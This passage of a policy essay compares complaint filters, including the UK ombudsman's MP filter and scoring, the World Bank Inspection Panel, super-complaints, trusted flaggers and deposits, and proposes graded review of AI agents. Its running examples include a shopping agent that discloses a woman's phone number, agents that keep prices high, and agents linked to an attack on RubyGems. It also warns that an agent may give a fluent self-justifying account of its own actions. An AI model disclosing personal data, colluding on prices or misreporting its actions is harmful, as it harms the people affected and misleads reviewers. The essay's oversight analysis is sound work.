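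The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, told MPs in March 2026 that the filter deters people from complaining about government services and that she would like it removed (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026). In *Complaints about UK government bodies and other public organisations*, PHSO says the filter is why so little of its casework concerns government. Health accounts for 80% to 85% of its work. This suggests that the filter deters complaints, but people may simply have more complaints about hospitals.

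PHSO's other figures don't settle the matter, because the 24,625 complaints it closed as not ready in 2024–25 include both those that had to go back to the organisation and those that had to go to an MP. Complaints about the Victims' Code, which sets out how public bodies should treat victims of crime, may provide a better test. Ansar explains in *Removing the MP Filter for Victims* that people have been able to take these complaints straight to the ombudsman since 29 January 2025, so researchers could compare the numbers before and after that date.

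The government has no plans to change the rule for other complaints. In an answer of 4 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026), the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said the filter helps backbench MPs hold the government to account and makes clear that the ombudsman serves Parliament. This argument from delegation, in Grant and Keohane's sense, is a good reason to tell MPs what their constituents complain about, but MPs can receive that information without the power to block complaints. PHSO was already preparing to show MPs complaint data for their own areas.

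A similar rule for agents would require complaints to come through the customer who dealt with the agent. It would keep out some unhelpful complaints, but it would also exclude most people whom an agent harms without dealing with them.

### Ranking complaints by seriousness

PHSO also filters complaints by importance. In April 2025 it began scoring health complaints out of ten, based on how badly the person suffered, whether a characteristic such as a disability played a part, whether the issue is of wider public concern, and whether it suggests a systemic fault. It first investigated complaints that scored three or more, but raised the minimum to four in November because it was receiving too many complaints.

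In February 2026 PHSO considered raising the minimum to five and decided against it. Its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, gave MPs an example of a complaint that scores four: a hospital discharged a woman who had a kidney tumour, nobody monitored her properly, and she developed cancer and died. PHSO asked the Treasury for more money instead, but Hilsenrath said it would have to reconsider if the Treasury refused. She agreed that a complaint that qualifies today might not qualify in six months.

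This filter is fairer than going through the MP, because it at least concerns the complaint. But a right to a review is worth less if it depends on the length of the queue, which stood at about 3,400 cases in March. The woman in the delivery notes might get a two for the disclosure of a phone number, or a much higher score if she were hiding from a violent former partner. The scorer would have to know that, and the woman might not think to mention it.

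PHSO reduces the damage from wrong rejections by keeping data from the complaints it doesn't investigate and searching it for patterns. If forty people complained that shopping agents had disclosed their details, and each complaint scored two, together they could still justify an investigation. Any organization that reviews agents could do the same with little extra work.

### The World Bank's test of who is affected

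The World Bank answers mainly to the governments that fund it, but since 1994 it has also had an Inspection Panel for people who say its projects have harmed them. The Panel has three members, reports to the Bank's Board instead of its managers, and examines whether the Bank broke its own policies.

The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) limit who can complain as an affected party, since nearly everyone is affected by something. Complainants must live in the country where the project is, claim that it has directly harmed them or probably will, and have first raised the problem with the Bank. The Panel then has 15 business days to check the request. It rejects requests that are frivolous or anonymous, repeat an earlier request without new evidence, or have no plausible link to the project. Complainants can ask the Panel to keep their names from the Bank and the borrowing government,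 so that the Panel knows who they are but people who might retaliate do not.

If the Panel registers a request, the Bank's managers have 21 business days to respond. The Panel then has another 21 to recommend for or against an investigation, which can go ahead only if the Board approves it. So complainants can compel a response but not an investigation, although under the rules the Board may not judge the merits when the Panel recommends one.

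The Panel's governing resolution, World Bank (2025), requires at least two people to complain together and specifies that the affected party may not be "a single individual". This is reasonable for a dam, which floods a whole valley, but it would work badly for agents. If the retailer's agent disclosed forty neighbours' numbers in forty separate emails, none of the forty victims could find another to complain with.

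The World Bank's Inspection Panel receives few complaints. It has received 186 since it began, or about six a year, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). The Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that it processed eight new requests in the 2025 financial year and registered six.

The Bank's Board asked a task force whether to merge the Panel with its other complaints bodies. The *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (Task Force on Integration of the WBG IAMs, 2026) found that the Panel has stricter requirements for complaints than the sister body that handles private-sector projects. The Panel feared that relaxing its rule that complainants approach the Bank first would bring too many cases. The task force disagreed, partly because the Bank's ordinary grievance service already handles many complaints and people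 seem willing to use it.

Practical obstacles, as well as formal rules, limit who can complain. According to the task force, many people don't know that the Bank paid for the road or dam, borrowers don't have to tell them about the Panel, and some people can't read well or use a computer. These obstacles exclude the people with the least education and money, even when their complaints are strong. People harmed by an AI agent may not know where to complain either.

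The rules may soon change. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards approved merging the Panel with two other bodies, and the existing rules apply in the meantime (World Bank (2026)). The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) noted in July that nobody had yet written the new body's policy, so it is unclear whether two people will still have to complain together.

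### Organisations that complain for others

Another way to limit complaints is to choose who may make them. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, consumer organisations designated by ministers, such as Citizens Advice and Which?, can make a super-complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority about any feature of a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a reply within 90 days saying what action it will take, if any, and why.

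In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority that companies in five markets, including broadband and home insurance, charged loyal customers more than new ones. It estimated that this cost customers about £4 billion a year. Few of them would have gone to court over their own share. The authority replied that December. Since January 2022 the financial regulator has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones.

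The authority has received only a handful of super-complaints since it took over this role in 2014. An organisation with a small staff and a reputation to protect has good reason to choose its cases carefully. The deadline also matters, as super-complaints about the police in England and Wales show. Designated organisations can make these too, but the law sets no 90-day limit for them, and the first one took two years to get an answer.

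This procedure would suit the case of the two shopping agents that each learned to keep wardrobe prices high, which cost 200,000 customers $3 each. It would help the woman in the delivery notes less, because one email isn't a feature of a market, she isn't the retailer's customer, and an organisation would first have to take an interest in her problem.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content to an online platform, but reports from trusted flaggers get priority. The platform must consider every report and normally tell the sender what it decided. A national regulator gives trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report carefully and objectively. These organisations must publish a report on their work at least once a year and can lose the status if too many of their reports are inaccurate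 or poorly supported. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones.

A trusted flagger can't make a platform remove anything. The value of the status also depends on the regulator that grants it. When Germany's regulator named the country's first trusted flagger in October 2024, critics accused the regulator of outsourcing censorship.

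The Nightingale Collective, which connected the German wiki to the attack on RubyGems, would be an obvious choice as a trusted flagger for agents. But a test based on past work might have excluded it in August 2026, before it made its best-known discoveries. The wiki's moderator, who saw the agents' posts nearly three months earlier, would have waited in the ordinary queue. That is acceptable if somebody eventually reads the ordinary queue. If the reviewer has time only for trusted flaggers, then in practice only they can start a review.

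### One gate after another, or a choice of gates

The effect of a filter also depends on how it combines with others. Early in 2026 PHSO decided to apply its scores to complaints about government as well, so an MP must refer those complaints and they must then score highly enough. The World Bank instead has alternative routes. Affected people can ask for an inspection, a single Board member can do so in special cases of serious alleged violations, and the whole Board can order an investigation at any time.

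Suppose the 1,000 reports from earlier, 10 of them genuine, go through two checks. Each check passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of the others, and their errors are independent. If a report must pass both checks, about 8 genuine reports and 10 others reach a review, so almost half the reviews concern genuine reports. If passing either check is enough, nearly all 10 genuine reports reach a review, along with 188 others. About 5% of reviews then concern genuine reports, just above the 4% at which a $400 review pays for itself.

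Requiring people to pass both checks saves more money than letting them pass either one, but it excludes more people. Offering a choice helps only if the two checks reject different people. If the retailer's complaints desk and the regulator both ask for a copy of the email, the woman fails both checks. A privacy organisation that accepts a description of what happened would be a more useful second route than another desk with the same form.

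### Who is put off by a deposit

A reviewer could also require complainants to put down a deposit, or bond, that they lose if the complaint fails. This is meant to deter people with weak cases.

Suppose the woman would gain $200 from a successful complaint and lose a $50 deposit from an unsuccessful one. If she thinks her chance of success is 20%, she expects to break even, because 20% of $200 and 80% of $50 are both $40. If she thinks her chance is lower, she does better not to complain.

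But her confidence depends on what the retailer has told her. She may have heard from a neighbour that a shop gave out her number, and think there is a 10% chance that an agent did it and that she can prove it. She is honest and may well be right, but the log she would need to check is on the retailer's computers. A deposit makes her less likely to ask for a review, so it rewards the retailer for withholding information from her.

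A person who pays a deposit to request a review is worse off if reviewers miss faults. If reviewers find the fault in only half of the genuine cases, as in the earlier example, she needs to be 40% confident that the agent was at fault before a request is worthwhile. Even if she were certain, she would have a 50% chance of losing her deposit.

A deposit also does little to deter a rival. A competing shop that stands to gain $5,000 from a successful complaint would risk $50 on a 1% chance of success. To make the rival wait until it was 20% confident of success, the reviewer would have to ask for a deposit of $1,250. The woman would then need to be 86% confident before she complained.

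It would be fairer to penalise only complainants who lie, not those who turn out to be wrong. This keeps the deterrent that Lupia and McCubbins describe, a risk of being caught, without punishing people for what they couldn't know. If a reviewer wants a deposit, it should ask for one after the complainant has received an explanation, when she can judge her chances better.

### A bar that rises with the consequence

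The filters described so far determine whether a complaint leads to a review. A review can have several steps, and some do far less harm than others if the complaint is mistaken. It makes sense to require little evidence before a reversible step that does little harm, and more before a damaging one.

The arithmetic is the same as for the deposit. Suppose keeping the log of one email costs $2 if the complaint is wrong and is worth $198 if it is right. Keeping it is then worthwhile if the complaint has even a 1% chance of being right. If pausing part of an agent's work costs $600 when the complaint is wrong and saves $1,400 when it is right, the chance needs to be at least 30%. A graded scheme could look like this:

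| Step | What the complainant must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | A specific act, such as one email | Nobody, because a valid request takes effect automatically |
| Explain what happened | That the act affected them | The deployer replies, and an independent reviewer can check the reply against the log |
| Pause part of the agent's work | Evidence that the fault will probably recur and that the pause would do less harm | The independent reviewer |
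| Impose a penalty | Proof that a company broke a rule | A public authority or a court, after hearing the company |

The later steps depend on the first. Shi and DiFranzo describe seven stages through which an action should remain traceable, from the permission for it to a challenge against it, and argue that this path breaks at its weakest connection. For example, a reviewer may see that an agent is misbehaving but have no authority to stop it, or a complaints procedure may exist but the complainant may be unable to identify the action.

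Automatic steps are also open to abuse, since someone could use an AI system to send 10,000 requests to preserve logs. The scheme would need to limit how many requests each person can make, and perhaps set a higher limit for organisations with a good record, similar to trusted flaggers.

### The email under the graded scheme

Suppose the retailer disputes the complaint about the email, saying that the driver's notes belong to the delivery record and that the agent was right to use them. The customer who received the email sends the email's reference number to the retailer. The retailer must keep the relevant log entries for 90 days and tell its AI supplier to do the same, but nobody has to read them yet.

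Only the fifth view, which lets anyone with evidence start a review, fully supports this step. Supporters of the first and second views would object that the retailer and its supplier should decide what they keep, and supporters of the third that only a public authority should give such orders. Strict supporters of the fourth would object that the email did the customer no harm. But the woman doesn't yet know about the email, so if she were the only person who could ask, the log might be gone before she did. Since the log contains her phone number, the retailer should lock the entries until somebody has a right to see them.

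The scheme then requires the retailer to tell the woman what the customer reported, and she can ask for an explanation. The retailer has 30 days to tell her what the agent disclosed, to how many people, and why. A person should write the reply from the log. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation used to justify its action. She would find it hard to question an agent's fluent account of itself.

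She doubts the reply, so the reviewer compares it with the log and finds that the retailer told the agent to answer questions about deliveries but said nothing about personal details. On the first view, the retailer owes her no explanation. Supporters of the second might accept the retailer writing to her but would object to an outsider checking the letter. On the third view, an authority should first decide whether the case is worth the effort. The fourth view supports this step most strongly. Supporters of the fifth would want the customer to get the explanation too, since he supplied the evidence, but her details don't concern him, so he needs to know only that the retailer has dealt with his report.

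The log also shows that the agent copied drivers' notes into 12 of its last 400 emails, so the fault is likely to recur, and the woman asks for a pause. The reviewer removes the agent's access to the notes but lets it keep answering customers. The pause ends after 14 days unless the reviewer renews it, or sooner if the retailer shows that it has fixed the problem.

The first and second views would object to an outsider interfering with a working agent. They would object much more strongly if the fault lay in the supplier's model, because pausing it would affect every other shop that used it. The reviewer should ask for more evidence in that case. Supporters of the third view could accept the pause if the reviewer were a public body. Some supporters of the fourth and fifth views would think the pause came too late, since the agent may have disclosed another neighbour's number while the reviewer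 was reading. A stop button like the ones on Wikipedia's bots would avoid that delay, but it would also let a rival halt the retailer's agent on the busiest shopping day of the year.

If the retailer broke data protection law, the last step is a penalty. A regulator decides whether to bring the case, and the retailer can defend itself and appeal. Supporters of the third view would not object. Supporters of the first and second would say that the retailer has already corrected its agent and that a fine adds nothing. That may be true of one careless email, but not of a company that ignored earlier warnings. Supporters of the fifth view might want private individuals to be able to seek the penalty, as in a qui tam suit.

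Under the fourth view, the regulator could still drop a case that matters a great deal to the woman. The scheme partly addresses this objection by separating her compensation claim from the penalty. If the regulator decides not to act, she can still sue, using the preserved log as evidence.
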